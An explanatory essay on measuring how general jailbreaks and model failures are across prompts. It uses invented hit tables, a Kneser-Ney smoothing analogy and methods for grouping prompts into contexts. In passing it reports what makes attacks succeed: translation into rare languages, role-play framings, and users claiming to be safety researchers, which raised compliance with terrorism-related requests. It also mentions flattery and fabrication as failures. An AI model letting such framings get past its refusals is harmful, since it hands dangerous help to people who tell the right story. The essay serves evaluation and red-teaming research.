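# Measuring how general a jailbreak or failure is across distinct prompts

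## What it means for a failure to be general

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a text it receives, called the prompt. Developers train most publicly available models to refuse certain prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. Users still find ways of asking that get past these refusals, and models also misbehave when nobody is trying to make them, for instance by flattering the user or making up facts. Either kind of failure is general to the extent that it occurs on many different prompts rather than on a few.

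Generality matters because users send prompts that testers haven't tried. Suppose one model fails a hundred times on a single prompt, and another fails once on each of a hundred prompts. The second model's failures give some reason to expect another on a new prompt, while the first model's may come from some oddity of the one prompt.

### Requests, framings, trials and hits

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user writes prompts to get round restrictions on the model's output. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes many jailbreaks as a harmful request inside a framing, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, that changes the surface of the request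 but not its intent. The request is what the user asks for, and the framing is how they present it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents reframing as a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). Leaving P unchanged also counts as a transformation, so a bare request is a request in the plainest framing. A jailbreak method is a recipe for producing such transformations, and an attacker can apply the same recipe to different requests, such as one about fraud and one about malware.

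A model can give different replies to the same prompt because it usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, twenty times each, using five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draw) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the twenty replies. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, the label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling.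 Larger models may be more or less consistent than these. Still, a single reply is weak evidence of how a model handles a prompt near the border between refusing and answering.

A person, a rule or another model also has to judge whether a reply shows the failure, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three open models with the same 50 requests. One method translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Under a rule that accepts any reply without a stock refusal phrase, this method succeeded in 144 of the 150 combinations of request and model. When a language model judged the replies using written scoring instructions, it succeeded in 4. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one of the models and found that 31 were translations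 of the request back into English. A translation is a reasonable reply to the prompt as the model received it but doesn't answer the underlying request, so the judge has to compare the reply with that request. The counts below assume a competent judge.

A trial is one reply sampled from the model, and a hit is a trial in which the judge finds the failure. A context is a setting in which the tester looks for the failure, and it counts once no matter how many trials the tester runs in it. For a jailbreak method, the context is usually a request, because the tester holds the method fixed and varies the request. For an undesired behaviour such as flattery, the context is usually a scenario or a framing. It is hard to decide how different two prompts must be to count as two contexts.

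The results of a test then fit into a table with contexts as rows and trials as columns. Here is a small invented one, with x for a hit:

| Context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | 10 |
| Request 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |
| Request 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · | x | · | · | · | 1 |
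| Request 4 | · | x | · | · | x | · | · | · | x | · | 3 |

The table shows 14 hits in 40 trials. The context count, the number of rows with at least one hit, is 3, so the context coverage is 3 out of 4. A tester who samples each prompt only once would see just one column, and in most columns Request 3 looks as safe as Request 2.

### Four senses of "general"

People who call a jailbreak or failure general may mean that it works across different requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's attacks on leading models, Davies uses "universal jailbreak" in this sense, for a recipe that a user can apply consistently to get accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project requires. He contrasts this with a model's one-off toxic reply. This kind of generality is always relative to a stated set of requests. On the same model, Davies's team needed about five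 hours to find a jailbreak for the biological misuse requests that the developer had specially protected, and about ten minutes for other harmful categories, though he calls time-to-jailbreak a rough metric. A recipe that works on every request in the easy categories may therefore fail in the protected one.

Success across framings or wordings is a separate kind of generality. A tester keeps the request the same and checks whether the model still answers when the role-play has a different setting or the user rephrases a sentence. For behaviours that nobody is trying to provoke, the framing or wording is often more natural to vary than the request. If a model overpraises a poem when the user claims to have written it, a tester will want to know whether it also overpraises a business plan, or the same poem when the user says a friend wrote it.

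"General" can also refer to repeated samples of one unchanged prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, calls this depth, in contrast to the breadth of a benchmark that covers many prompts with about one reply to each. Nguyen and colleagues put their 50 requests to Llama 2, an older open model, with no jailbreak. The language-model judge counted none of the requests as successes in the baseline run, but counted half of them after 100 replies to each. This finding concerns persistence with the same request. If a request yields one harmful reply in a hundred tries, a thousand more tries would tell the tester more about that request, but not whether other requests would also succeed.

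Finally, a jailbreak may work on models other than the one it was developed on. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines this as transferability. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes it from universality, meaning that the same attack works on arbitrary inputs. An attack could have either property without the other. A string of characters optimised on one model might make that model comply with almost every request but have no effect on other models, and a prompt that works for only one request might work on ten models.

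Transfer also depends on the pair of models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured it for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, in this case web pages. Injections that had hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked the other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that had hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. This is probably because attacks that work on the most robust model tend to work on weaker ones too, while the reverse is often not true. In a comparison of jailbreaks, *SoK* (2026) found an average transfer rate of about 43% for the best attack. A table of contexts and trials for a single model can't show transfer, which requires a second table for a second model. What follows covers generality across requests and across framings, on one model at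 a time. It includes repeated samples because they fill the table's columns.

### Two failures in forty contexts

A tester looks for two hypothetical failures, A and B, in the same 40 contexts. Each failure gets 10 trials per context, for a total of 400.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts with ten hits | 6 | 0 |
| Contexts with three hits | 0 | 2 |
| Contexts with two hits | 0 | 8 |
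| Contexts with one hit | 0 | 18 |
| Contexts with no hit | 34 | 12 |
| Hits, out of 400 trials | 60 (15%) | 40 (10%) |
| Contexts with at least one hit, out of 40 | 6 (15%) | 28 (70%) |

A has 50% more hits than B, but B has occurred in more than four times as many contexts. Which is more general depends on what one wants to know about the next prompt.

An operator who expects each user to send a prompt once will care about the chance of failure in one trial on a new prompt. The estimate is 15% for A and 10% for B, so A is the more general failure in this sense, even though B has turned up nearly everywhere. (With only 40 contexts, all these estimates are rough.)

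For an attacker who can retry a prompt, the relevant measure is the share of new prompts that fail at least once in ten trials, estimated at 15% for A and 70% for B. Retrying does not help with A, which either always occurs in a context or never does. It helps a great deal with B, provided that the 28 contexts are really distinct and the single hits are not the judge's mistakes.

Someone else may need the failure to occur dependably, say in a task with many steps and no chance to discard bad replies. The relevant measure is then the share of prompts that fail reliably, and the tester has to choose a threshold for that. At a threshold of nine hits out of ten, A's share is 15% and B's is zero. Lowering the threshold to three hits raises B's share to 5%, or 2 prompts.

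The 70% coverage comes from a test with ten trials per context, and it would be different with more or fewer trials. Every column of A's table contains six hits, while a column of B's contains four on average, each in a different context. With one trial per prompt, the tester would therefore have found A in more contexts than B on average. With two trials per prompt, B is already ahead, averaging between seven and eight contexts.

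Real tests show the same dependence on the number of trials. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, once with 5 trials per prompt and once with 150. The hit rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one hit doubled, from 771 to 1,554. With a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the hit rate was 0.63% both times, while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. The hit rate therefore didn't reveal that hundreds more prompts could fail. Some of the increase may be spurious, because the automatic judge agreed with a human reader on 80% of the 200 replies checked, and a single wrong verdict in 150 trials is enough to count a prompt as failing.

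The pattern across prompts can also change while the average hit rate stays steady. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies to 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings. The average chance of a hit in one trial stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But as they raised the temperature, the chance fell for many prompts, and more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it. This shifted the results some way from A's pattern towards B's. They liken comparing a one-trial rate with an at-least-once rate to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

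### Equal and unequal numbers of trials

In the example of A and B, nobody needs to count contexts to estimate the chance of failure in one trial on a new prompt. The plain hit rate already does it. Let there be m contexts, with hᵢ hits in nᵢ trials in context i. If a new prompt is as likely to resemble any one of these contexts as any other, the natural estimate is the average of the contexts' own hit rates,

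(1/m) × Σ (hᵢ / nᵢ),

whereas the plain hit rate pools everything,

Σ hᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

When every context has the same number of trials n, both expressions reduce to Σ hᵢ / (m × n), which is 60/400 (15%) for A and 40/400 for B. A's hit rate already reflects the fact that its hits fall in only six contexts, because the denominator includes the trials from the 34 contexts without a hit. The concentration of A's hits also affects how far one should trust the 15%.

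The pooled rate and the average of the contexts' own rates stop agreeing when some contexts get far more trials than others. This can easily happen, because testers have a reason to go back to prompts that worked. Suppose that after the first round the tester runs another 90 trials in each of the six contexts where A had hits, and that all of them are hits. A now has 600 hits in 940 trials, a pooled rate of 64%. The results in the other 34 contexts haven't changed, and the average of the contexts' own rates is still 6/40, or 15%. A comparison of raw hits would put A ahead of B by 600 to 40, a factor of fifteen, when the estimated chances of a hit on a new prompt are 15% and 10%. Collections of failure reports from users are even worse in this respect, since they usually contain the hits without the number of trials.

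Counting each context once removes this distortion, because A's context count is 6 before and after the extra trials. But with unequal testing, the contexts tested most still tend to be the ones that enter the count. If a failure has the same 1% chance per trial in two contexts, a context with 10 trials has about a 10% chance of showing at least one hit, and a context with 100 trials has about a 63% chance. A fair comparison of coverage therefore needs the same number of trials in each context. If the data are already uneven, an analyst can keep only the first ten trials from every row and drop rows with fewer.

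## Counting contexts instead of occurrences in n-gram language models

Like a collection of failure reports, a large body of text is uneven in ways nobody planned. A word may have thousands of chances to appear after one word and only two or three after another. Before neural networks became standard, researchers who built language models had to use such text to predict which words would appear in contexts where they had never been seen. For these cases, Kneser and Ney proposed a method in 1995 that counts the different contexts a word has appeared in and ignores how often it appeared in each. They gave a mathematical justification for counting contexts, and others have since tested the method on millions of words.

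### Word pairs that never occurred

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. A bigram model, where n is 2, looks only at the word immediately before. Write C(v w) for the number of times that word w follows word v in the training text, and C(v) for the number of times that v occurs. The obvious estimate of the chance that w comes next after v is

C(v w) / C(v).

Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, show the trouble with estimating word probabilities directly from counts, using a training text of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". The model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the word before it. "John read a book" has a probability of about 0.06, but "Cher read a book" has a probability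 of zero because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text. In speech recognition, a major use of these models, a zero meant that the recogniser could never transcribe the sentence correctly, however clear the recording.

Smoothing methods take some probability from pairs that occurred and give it to pairs that didn't. For example, adding one to the count of every possible pair raises the probability of "Cher read a book" to about 0.00003. But this gives every word that never followed "Cher" the same probability of following it, so "Cher Moby" becomes as likely as "Cher read". A better method needs a rule for how much probability to take from the pairs that occurred and how to divide it among the others.

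In a 1991 experiment, Church and Gale measured how much to subtract from word-pair counts. They counted pairs in 22 million words of Associated Press newswire, then checked how often the same pairs occurred in another 22 million words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recount the experiment in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

| Occurrences in the first text | Average occurrences in the second text |
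|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 |
| 1 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 4.21 |
| 9 | 8.26 |

Pairs that occurred four times in the first text occurred 3.23 times on average in the second. The average is lower because rare pairs vastly outnumber common ones, so the pairs with a count of four include many rarer pairs that occurred unusually often in the first text by chance. For counts of two or more, the shortfall is always close to 0.75. Absolute discounting therefore subtracts a fixed discount d, such as 0.75, from the count of every pair that occurred.

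Let N(v·) be the number of different words that follow v. Subtracting d from the count of each of them frees a share of the probability after v, namely

λ(v) = d × N(v·) / C(v).

The model then distributes this share according to a general estimate P(w) of how likely each word is when one ignores the word before it:

P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − d, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × P(w).

Ordinary absolute discounting bases P(w) on how often w occurs in the whole text. Kneser and Ney changed that part.

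### "Kong" and "glasses"

Jurafsky and Martin ask which word should complete the sentence "I can't see without my reading ...". Suppose that neither "glasses" nor "Kong" follows "reading" in the training text, so the model has to fall back on P(w). "Kong" may well be the more frequent word because of Hong Kong, and a model that goes by frequency will then prefer it. But "Kong" is frequent only after "Hong", whereas "glasses" follows many different words. Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore replaces P(w) with the continuation probability

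Q(w) = N(·w) / N(··),

where N(·w) is the number of different words that come before w somewhere in the text, and N(··) is the number of different word pairs in the text.

N(·w) is also the number of times w followed a word it had never followed before, because every pair was new the first time it occurred. Chen and Goodman illustrate this with a model that learns as it goes through the text. The model relies heavily on its general estimate whenever it encounters a pair for the first time. If it counts how often each word completes one of these new pairs, its final count for w is N(·w).

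Suppose a training text has 2,000 words and 500 different word pairs. "Kong" occurs 100 times, always after "Hong", and "glasses" occurs 20 times, after 12 different words. "Reading" occurs ten times and is followed by four different words, none of them "Kong" or "glasses". With a discount of 0.75, 30% of the probability after "reading" is redistributed (0.75 × 4 / 10).

| | "Kong" | "glasses" |
|---|---|---|
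| Occurrences | 100 | 20 |
| Different preceding words | 1 | 12 |
| General estimate from frequency | 100/2,000 = 5% | 20/2,000 = 1% |
| Continuation probability | 1/500 = 0.2% | 12/500 = 2.4% |
| Probability after "reading", using frequency | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Probability after "reading", using Kneser-Ney | 0.06% | 0.72% |

Estimating from word frequency makes "Kong" five times as likely as "glasses" to follow "reading", whereas estimating from the number of different contexts each word appears in makes "glasses" twelve times as likely as "Kong".

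The full equation, known as interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing, is

P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − d, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × N(·w) / N(··).

The low continuation probability of "Kong" hardly affects what the model predicts after "Hong". If "Hong" occurs 100 times and "Kong" follows every time, the first term alone is 99.25%, and the second adds less than 0.002%. So the context count matters for contexts with no direct evidence in the training data, while predictions for contexts with plenty of evidence stay close to the observed rate.

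In between, both terms contribute. If "glasses" had been one of the four words that followed "reading", and had appeared once in those ten occurrences, its estimated chance there would be 2.5% from the first term plus 0.72% from the second, well below the raw rate of 10%. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) also describes a "backoff" version, which uses the continuation probability only for pairs that never occurred. It does worse because it relies on the count alone for every other pair, and a count of one or two is poor evidence.

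### Deriving the context count

Kneser and Ney gave a stricter argument than the intuition about "Kong". They required the smoothed model to reproduce each word's overall frequency in the training text. Averaged over all the preceding words, the model should predict "Kong" as often as it appears in the text. Chen and Goodman derive the formula from this requirement as follows.

Each preceding word v occurs C(v) times, and each time the model expects w with probability P(w | v). The requirement is therefore

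C(w) = Σ C(v) × P(w | v),

where the sum runs over all preceding words v. Now substitute the equation for absolute discounting, with an unknown Q(w) as the general estimate. C(v) cancels in both terms.

The first term becomes the sum of C(v w) − d over the words that actually precede w. The counts C(v w) add up to C(w), and the discount comes off once for each different preceding word, so this sum is C(w) − d × N(·w). In the second term, the numbers N(v·) add up to the number of different pairs in the text, N(··). That leaves

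C(w) = C(w) − d × N(·w) + d × Q(w) × N(··).

C(w) drops out, then d, and the result is Q(w) = N(·w) / N(··).

Discounting subtracts d from a word's count for every different word that comes before it, however often each pair occurs, and the general estimate has to restore exactly that amount. In the example, "Kong" loses 0.75 of an occurrence and "glasses" loses 12 × 0.75 = 9. Across the whole text, discounting frees 500 × 0.75 = 375 occurrences to redistribute. Sharing them out by frequency would give "Kong" 18.75 and "glasses" 3.75, so the model would predict about 118 occurrences of "Kong" instead of 100 and fewer than 15 of "glasses" instead of 20. Sharing them out by number of contexts returns 0.75 to "Kong" and 9 to "glasses".

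This result holds for any discount between 0 and 1, as long as the discount is the same for every pair. If the model instead took 10% off every count, each word would lose in proportion to its occurrences, and the same requirement would give ordinary frequency as the general estimate. The case for counting contexts therefore depends on an empirical fact about text, the nearly constant shortfall that Church and Gale found. Chen and Goodman confirmed it on other news text, where the ideal discount rose quickly over the lowest counts and then levelled off. Methods with proportional discounts took too little from low counts and too much from high ones.

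### Tests on new text

In the journal version of their study, Chen and Goodman (1999) compared the most widely used smoothing methods on four collections of text: the Brown corpus of mixed English, business news, telephone conversations and broadcast news. They varied the training text from about a hundred sentences to about ten million, and tuned each method's settings on separate text. They scored the methods by cross-entropy, the average number of bits per word needed to encode new text using the model's probabilities, so a lower score means better predictions.

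Kneser-Ney smoothing and a modified version of it beat every other method on all four collections and at every size, for both word pairs and triples. The modified version uses three discounts, for counts of one, two, and three or more. The gap between the best method and a mediocre one could be 0.2 bits per word or more. In a separate test with 20 language models, each bit of improvement lowered the speech recognition error rate by about 5.4 percentage points, so an improvement of 0.2 bits would lower it by only about one point.

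Absolute discounting differs from Kneser-Ney smoothing mainly in using ordinary frequencies for its general estimate, so comparing the two isolates the effect of counting contexts. Absolute discounting was among the weakest methods Chen and Goodman plotted, and with very little training text it did worse than their simple baseline. They concluded that changing the general estimate affected performance more than anything else they examined.

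They also broke the scores down by how often each word triple had occurred in 75 million words of training text. Kneser-Ney's advantage came from triples that had occurred rarely or never. It was good but unremarkable on frequent triples, as one would expect if the context count matters only when there is little direct evidence. Even with ten million training sentences, triples with a count of zero still accounted for about 40% of the baseline's total cross-entropy.

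Teh (2006), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, shows that the formula approximates Bayesian inference in a hierarchical model, in which the word probabilities for each context are variations on a shared set of probabilities. Boyd-Graber, in the lecture slides *Language Models*, compares each preceding word to a restaurant and each occurrence of a following word to a customer. A customer either joins a table that already has the same word or opens a new one. Opening a table also adds a customer to a shared restaurant, which represents the general estimate. Kneser-Ney smoothing amounts to allowing each word only one table per restaurant. In the text "a a a b a c", the letter "a" occurs four times but adds only three customers to the shared restaurant, because it follows only the start of the text, itself and "b".

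The full Bayesian model lets a word have several tables in the same restaurant, so a word that occurs many times in one context can count more than once towards the general estimate. Teh reports in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes* that this predicts new text better than interpolated Kneser-Ney, though Boyd-Graber describes the gain as slight. Counting each context exactly once is therefore an approximation, because repeated occurrences carry some information about new contexts, though apparently not much.

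### Putting failures in place of words

The same idea applies to jailbreaks and other failures, with a failure mode in place of the word and a context in place of the preceding word. A jailbreak that works repeatedly on only one request resembles "Kong". One that works on many requests resembles "glasses" and should get a higher estimated chance of working on an untried request. Once a particular request has been tested many times, its estimate should rest mainly on its own results, just as the estimate for "Kong" after "Hong" rests mainly on how often that pair occurs. Failure A in the earlier example occurred in 15% of its contexts, but 15% would be the wrong prediction for the six contexts where it occurred ten times out of ten.

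This transfer is an analogy, not an established method for evaluating language models. It depends on three premises, any of which can be false.

*Hits in different contexts are more nearly independent evidence than repeated hits in one context.* Repeated hits share whatever quirk of the prompt produced the first one. Similarly, Goodman notes that someone who has used a word is likely to use it again. Larsen's repeated sampling of harmful prompts supports the premise about repeated hits for language models, since most prompts received the same label for all twenty replies.

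Chen and Goodman found an extreme case of repetition by accident. Several methods, including the standard form of Kneser-Ney, did unusually badly on one training set of 30,000 telephone sentences because it contained a long passage twice. The second copy raised the counts without adding evidence about how people talk. This left abnormally few triples with a count of one, which made the discounts unsuitable for new text.

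The premise doesn't hold for every failure. If every context had the same 10% chance of a hit in each trial, we would expect about 14 of the 40 contexts to have no hits, 15 to have one, 8 to have two and 2 to have three. Failure B's figures of 12, 18, 8 and 2 are very close to that, so B may occur at random, regardless of context. If so, a second hit in the same context would be as informative as a hit in a different one, and counting contexts would discard useful data. The more a failure clusters in particular contexts, the more reason there is to count contexts rather than hits.

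These estimates assume that the contexts tried resemble those to come. The experiments on text met this assumption because Church and Gale took their second 22 million words from the same newswire as the first, and Chen and Goodman took their test sentences from just after the training sentences in the same collection. Their results therefore concern new text from a familiar source. A tester who has tried forty role-plays has learned something about the forty-first, but much less about requests in code or in another language. Attackers make the assumption even less likely to hold by choosing contexts where they expect the attack to work.

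The division into contexts should track the causes of the failure. A bigram model counts each distinct spelling of the preceding word as a separate context. If the training text spelled "Hong" in twelve ways, "Kong" would have twelve contexts, as many as "glasses", although its use would not have changed. A tester who changes the punctuation of one prompt twelve times may overcount contexts in the same way.

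Even words can be divided in better ways than by exact spelling. Goodman points out that "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" are some evidence for "party on Tuesday", and some n-gram models pool similar words for this reason. Neural language models represent contexts on a continuous scale of similarity, and Boyd-Graber says this works better. Prompts are harder to divide than words because they can differ in topic, purpose, tone and format at once.

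### Where failures differ from words

Even if all three premises hold, the formula doesn't fully apply to failures. Only one word can come next, so the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, and one word can become more likely only if others become less likely. Failure rates don't have to add up to 1, because the same reply can flatter the user and make up a fact. A model may have many common failures or none.

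This changes what one should divide the context count by. Kneser-Ney divides by the number of distinct pairs of a failure and a context. A occurred in 6 contexts and B in 28, which makes 34 pairs, so the formula gives 6/34, or 18%, for A and 28/34, or 82%, for B. When one of the two failures turns up in a context where it hasn't occurred before, these figures estimate how likely it is to be A or B. They would be the same if the tester had found those hits after trying 4,000 contexts instead of 40. To estimate how likely each failure is to show up in a new context, given ten trials, one has to divide by the number of contexts tried, which gives the coverage figures of 15% and 70%.

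The constant discount is just as doubtful. Word pairs are mostly very rare, so their counts tend to fall in a second sample, and by a similar amount whatever the first count was. If failure A always occurs in its six contexts, a second round of ten trials would again produce ten hits in each. If failure B occurs at random, contexts with three hits in the first round would average about one in the second, and so would contexts with none. Neither pattern matches the roughly constant drop in Church and Gale's table. Because the derivation needs a constant discount, it doesn't prove that context counts are the right general estimate for failures. The better reason for using them is the first premise, that repeated hits in one context often add little.

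Kneser-Ney also ignores how many chances a word had to appear in the contexts where it never did. A well-run test records the number of trials in every context, including those without a hit, and discarding these numbers would waste information. The analogy is therefore most useful for data that resemble a corpus, such as user reports. Even in such data, a failure will tend to have a higher count if people try it in more contexts.

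Another difference is that the full set of possible contexts is known for an n-gram model but not for a jailbreak. Chen and Goodman fixed the vocabulary of each collection in advance, at sizes from 9,800 words for the telephone conversations to 53,850 for the Brown corpus, and replaced any other word with a single placeholder, so they could list every context that might arise. Because nobody can list every way of framing a request, a tester who has tried forty framings can say that a jailbreak worked in 28 of them, but not what share of all framings the forty represent.

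Finally, people searching for jailbreaks choose prompts to make a language model fail and keep the ones that work, whereas journalists don't choose their words for that purpose. A high context count may therefore reflect how much effort went into the search as well as how general the failure is.

Testers could check the analogy much as Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods. They would take many failure modes, set aside some of the contexts, and count both hits and contexts in the rest. If context counts predicted which failures occur in the held-out contexts better than hit counts did, that would be direct evidence for using context counts. For a fair comparison, the data should include unequal numbers of trials, because the two counts are most likely to disagree when trials are unequal. Testers should also set aside whole groups of related prompts, so that a reworded copy of a tested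 prompt isn't counted as a new context.

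## What counts as a distinct context

In a bigram model, two contexts are distinct if they are spelled differently. For prompts, someone has to choose the grain of the count, which is the smallest difference that makes two prompts separate contexts.

### One set of prompts at six grains

Take an invented set of 200 prompts that all got past a model's refusals, no two of them exactly alike.

| Grain | Two prompts are one context if they ... | Context count |
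|---|---|---|
| Exact text | match character for character | 200 |
| Text without near-duplicates | differ by only a few words | 80 |
| Template | share fixed wording with a slot for the request | 30 |
| Framing | use the same device, such as a role-play | 9 |
| Request | ask for the same thing | 6 |
| Harm category | ask for the same kind of harmful help | 2 |

The count drops from 200 prompts to 80 because people often changed a name or a punctuation mark and tried again. The remaining 80 use 30 templates, since a user who finds wording that works can paste other requests into it. Many templates are variations on the same idea, such as role-plays with different characters, so the 30 templates reduce to nine framings.

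The 200 prompts can also be grouped by request. Any of the six requests can appear in any of the nine framings, so grouping by request isn't a coarser version of grouping by framing. A tester can account for both by counting distinct pairs of framing and request. There are 54 possible pairs, of which the 200 prompts might include 34.

What to count as a distinct context depends on how future prompts will differ from the tested ones. If users are likely to bring new requests in familiar framings, the six requests are a small sample, however many prompts were tested. If a developer worries about the same few dangerous requests in new framings, the nine framings matter more.

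A coarser grain lowers the context count but can raise coverage. Suppose a method works on 6 of 60 requests, a coverage of 10%. If the requests fall into six categories of ten, and each category contains one of the successes, coverage by category is 100%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the grain is stated. To calculate coverage, the tester also has to group the failed attempts by the same rule as the successful ones. The 200 prompts above are all successes, so the tester can count their contexts at any grain but can't calculate coverage.

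### The user's stated purpose

Counting framings separately from requests is useful only if the framing changes the result for the same request. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has measured this for one kind of framing, the user's stated purpose. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives the results of a July pilot with 27 models, and *Guardrails Under Test*, an article by the group's director, describes the design. The group wrote each prompt in three versions, in which the user declared a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. It sent every prompt once, with no follow-up. Changing the declared purpose from harm to research raised the share of requests that the models complied with from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was identical.

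In October 2026 the group published a larger test of 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. According to The National, users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, while users who said they were safety researchers got one in 16.9%, nearly nine times as often. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), a Czech news report, gives both figures as averages over standard models, so they exclude copies modified to remove their safeguards, which answer nearly everything under either framing.

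Both rates were much lower in October than in July, but the two runs used different sets of models and questions, so only the comparison within each run is informative. The gap between a declared terrorist and a researcher doesn't show whether models answer the terrorist less often than a user who gives no purpose, answer the researcher more often, or both. A usable answer also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* notes that the benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it.

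Still, a tester who tried only the terrorist framing would have concluded that these models almost never help, which is wrong for users who give a different story. Refusals also varied by request. In the July pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or acquiring firearms. Varying only the framing or only the request would miss part of this variation.

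### Grouping prompts by wording, meaning or label

A person can group a few dozen prompts by reading them, but thousands of prompts require a program, and the tester's choices when setting up the program affect the count.

The method that needs the least computation compares wording. A program lists every run of n consecutive words in each prompt, called its n-grams, then divides the number of n-grams that two prompts share by the number of different n-grams in the two combined. For example, "Write a short poem about my old dog" and the same sentence ending in "cat" each contain six three-word runs. They share five, and there are seven different runs in total, so the overlap is 5/7, or 71%. With single words, the overlap is 7/9, or 78%. If the tester treats anything above 75% as a near-duplicate, the program merges the two sentences when it compares single words but not when it compares three-word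 runs. "Compose some verses on the elderly hound I own" shares no words with either sentence, so it always counts as new, though it asks for much the same thing as the first.

Comparing wording also gives every word the same importance. Suppose two 60-word prompts differ by one word in the middle, "researcher" in one and "terrorist" in the other. They share 55 of 61 three-word runs, or 90%, and most near-duplicate filters would discard one. But the results from Tech Against Terrorism suggest that a model may treat the two quite differently.

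Embeddings work better for detecting paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists; it equals 1 when the directions are the same and generally falls as the texts have less in common. The tester sets a threshold, and the program groups prompts whose similarity exceeds it.

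A similarity threshold alone doesn't determine how prompts are grouped. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.8, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.6. At a threshold of 0.75, a program that links any two similar prompts puts all three in one group, because B connects A to C. A program that requires every pair in a group to pass the threshold makes two groups. At a threshold of 0.85, both programs make three groups.

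The tester also has to choose what to embed. The embedding of a whole prompt reflects its subject as well as its framing, so a role-play about fraud may be closer to other prompts about fraud than to other role-plays. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreaks in real chatbot conversations, avoided this problem by embedding descriptions of the tactics. The researchers began with 16,854 harmful prompts from two public collections, read about 200 of them and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through every prompt, separated the underlying request from the tactics, and named and defined any tactic that wasn't on the list. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers clustered them by definition, not by name, because tactics with very different names sometimes had the same definition. A similarity threshold of 0.75 gave 5,688 clusters.

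The combined total of 5,688 clusters is hard to interpret. Separately, the two collections gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, which add up to 6,429, only 741 more than the combined total. The great majority of clusters therefore seem to have occurred in only one collection. Users may invent thousands of rare tricks, or the threshold may split common tricks into many variants. Either would produce this pattern, and the clustering results don't distinguish between them.

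A threshold can still be useful if it is the same for everything being compared. *WildTeaming at Scale* also tested automated attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small and now very old model. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks from human-written prompts, succeeded on 89.3% of requests, and the study's own method succeeded on 93.1%. The researchers then gave each method 30 tries per request and averaged its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks, counting attacks as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. The study's method scored 88.1%. AutoDAN scored 19.4%, which is about what a method would score if it nearly always found one attack but never found a second.

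The remaining method is to have people or a model assign each prompt to a category in a taxonomy. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a taxonomy of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, grouped into 13 pillars and four domains, so the same set of prompts could count as at most 4, 13 or 152 contexts, depending on which level is used. A taxonomy also shows which categories haven't been tested, whereas clustering can only find groups that are already in the data. The July pilot covered 26 of the 152 categories.

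However, prompts don't always fit one category. When each prompt has about six tactics, as in the chatbot conversations, a framing is usually a combination of them. Counting the 35 hand-made tactics separately gives at most 35 contexts, while counting every pair gives up to 595. An analyst may also put a new framing in the nearest existing category and so fail to count it. Because the count depends so much on these choices, the tester should fix the grouping before looking at which prompts succeeded, and report the count for more than one threshold.

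### The effective number of contexts

Even with the groups settled, a raw count of framings treats one with a single hit the same as one with a hundred. Suppose 120 of the 200 invented prompts are role-plays and each of the eight other framings has ten. The raw count is 9, even though role-plays account for 60% of the hits and each other framing for only 5%.

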